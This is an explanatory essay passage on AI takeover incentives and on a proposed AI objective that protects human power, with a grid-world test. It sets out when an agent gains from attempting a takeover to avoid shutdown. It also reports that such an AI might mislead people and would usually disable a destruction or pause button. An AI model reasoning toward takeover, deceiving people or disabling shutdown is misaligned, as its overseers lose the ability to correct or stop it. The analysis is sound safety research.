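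But if a takeover can fail, whether B should attempt one depends heavily on the length of its job. With ten steps to do, B should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 91%. With 100 steps, B has only a 37% chance of finishing under A's control, so a takeover needs only a slightly higher chance of success to be worth attempting. An optimiser that gave up nothing to attempt a takeover would need a 51% chance. A satisficer with a short job is therefore much safer than an optimiser, but one with a long job can be more dangerous. A could remove either satisficer's reason to attempt a takeover by guaranteeing not to switch it off until it has finished.

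### Building an AI to protect human power

A designer might try to make the stronger agent aim for weaker agents to have control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI whose objective is to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. The AI considers many goals a person might have and estimates their chance of achieving each one. It doesn't try to learn what the person actually wants, because preferences change and are hard to infer.

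For one person, the measure of power is

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V_g^{\,2}$$

$V_g$ is the person's chance of achieving goal $g$ if they wanted it. Like POWER, this covers many possible goals, but POWER assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes, limited information, habits and social norms. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has 0 bits, because four chances of 1/2 squared add up to 1. (The exponent of 2 is a setting that the designer can change. A higher one makes reliability count for more.)

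The AI also has to weigh one person's power against another's. Its score includes a penalty for each person, equal to 1 divided by the sum in the formula. If a person with two certain options loses one, their penalty rises from 1/2 to 1. Giving more options to someone else who already has two lowers that person's penalty by less than 1/2, however many options the AI adds. So the AI can't raise its score by taking away one person's last real choice to give more options to another person who already has two. Heitzig and Potham add a similar preference for spreading power over time. They also have the AI favour better actions without always choosing the best one, in case the measure misses something important.

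They then work out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would often ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, which reduces mistakes and keeps the choice open for longer. It would make promises about how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan around them. It would also limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. The limit may still be too high, because with an exponent of 2, their formula implies that a person would pick the option they wanted only about half the time.

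Other results are less welcome. The AI might mislead people about what others will do if the false belief helped them achieve more. It could also become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since people would permanently lose its help. It might also disable a button that paused it if it thought it was helping people enough.

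Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. A locked door separated the person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square this was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The result is encouraging, but the test was very easy compared with the situations that make domination a problem. It involved only one person, opening the door harmed nobody, and the robot gave up nothing by helping. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach. An important test would let the person gain control only if the robot lost some, as with the pause button.

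Even if the approach worked, people would depend on the AI's estimate of their power. In Pettit's terms, they would be like a slave with a kindly master, unless they could correct the AI's objective or switch it off even when it disagreed.
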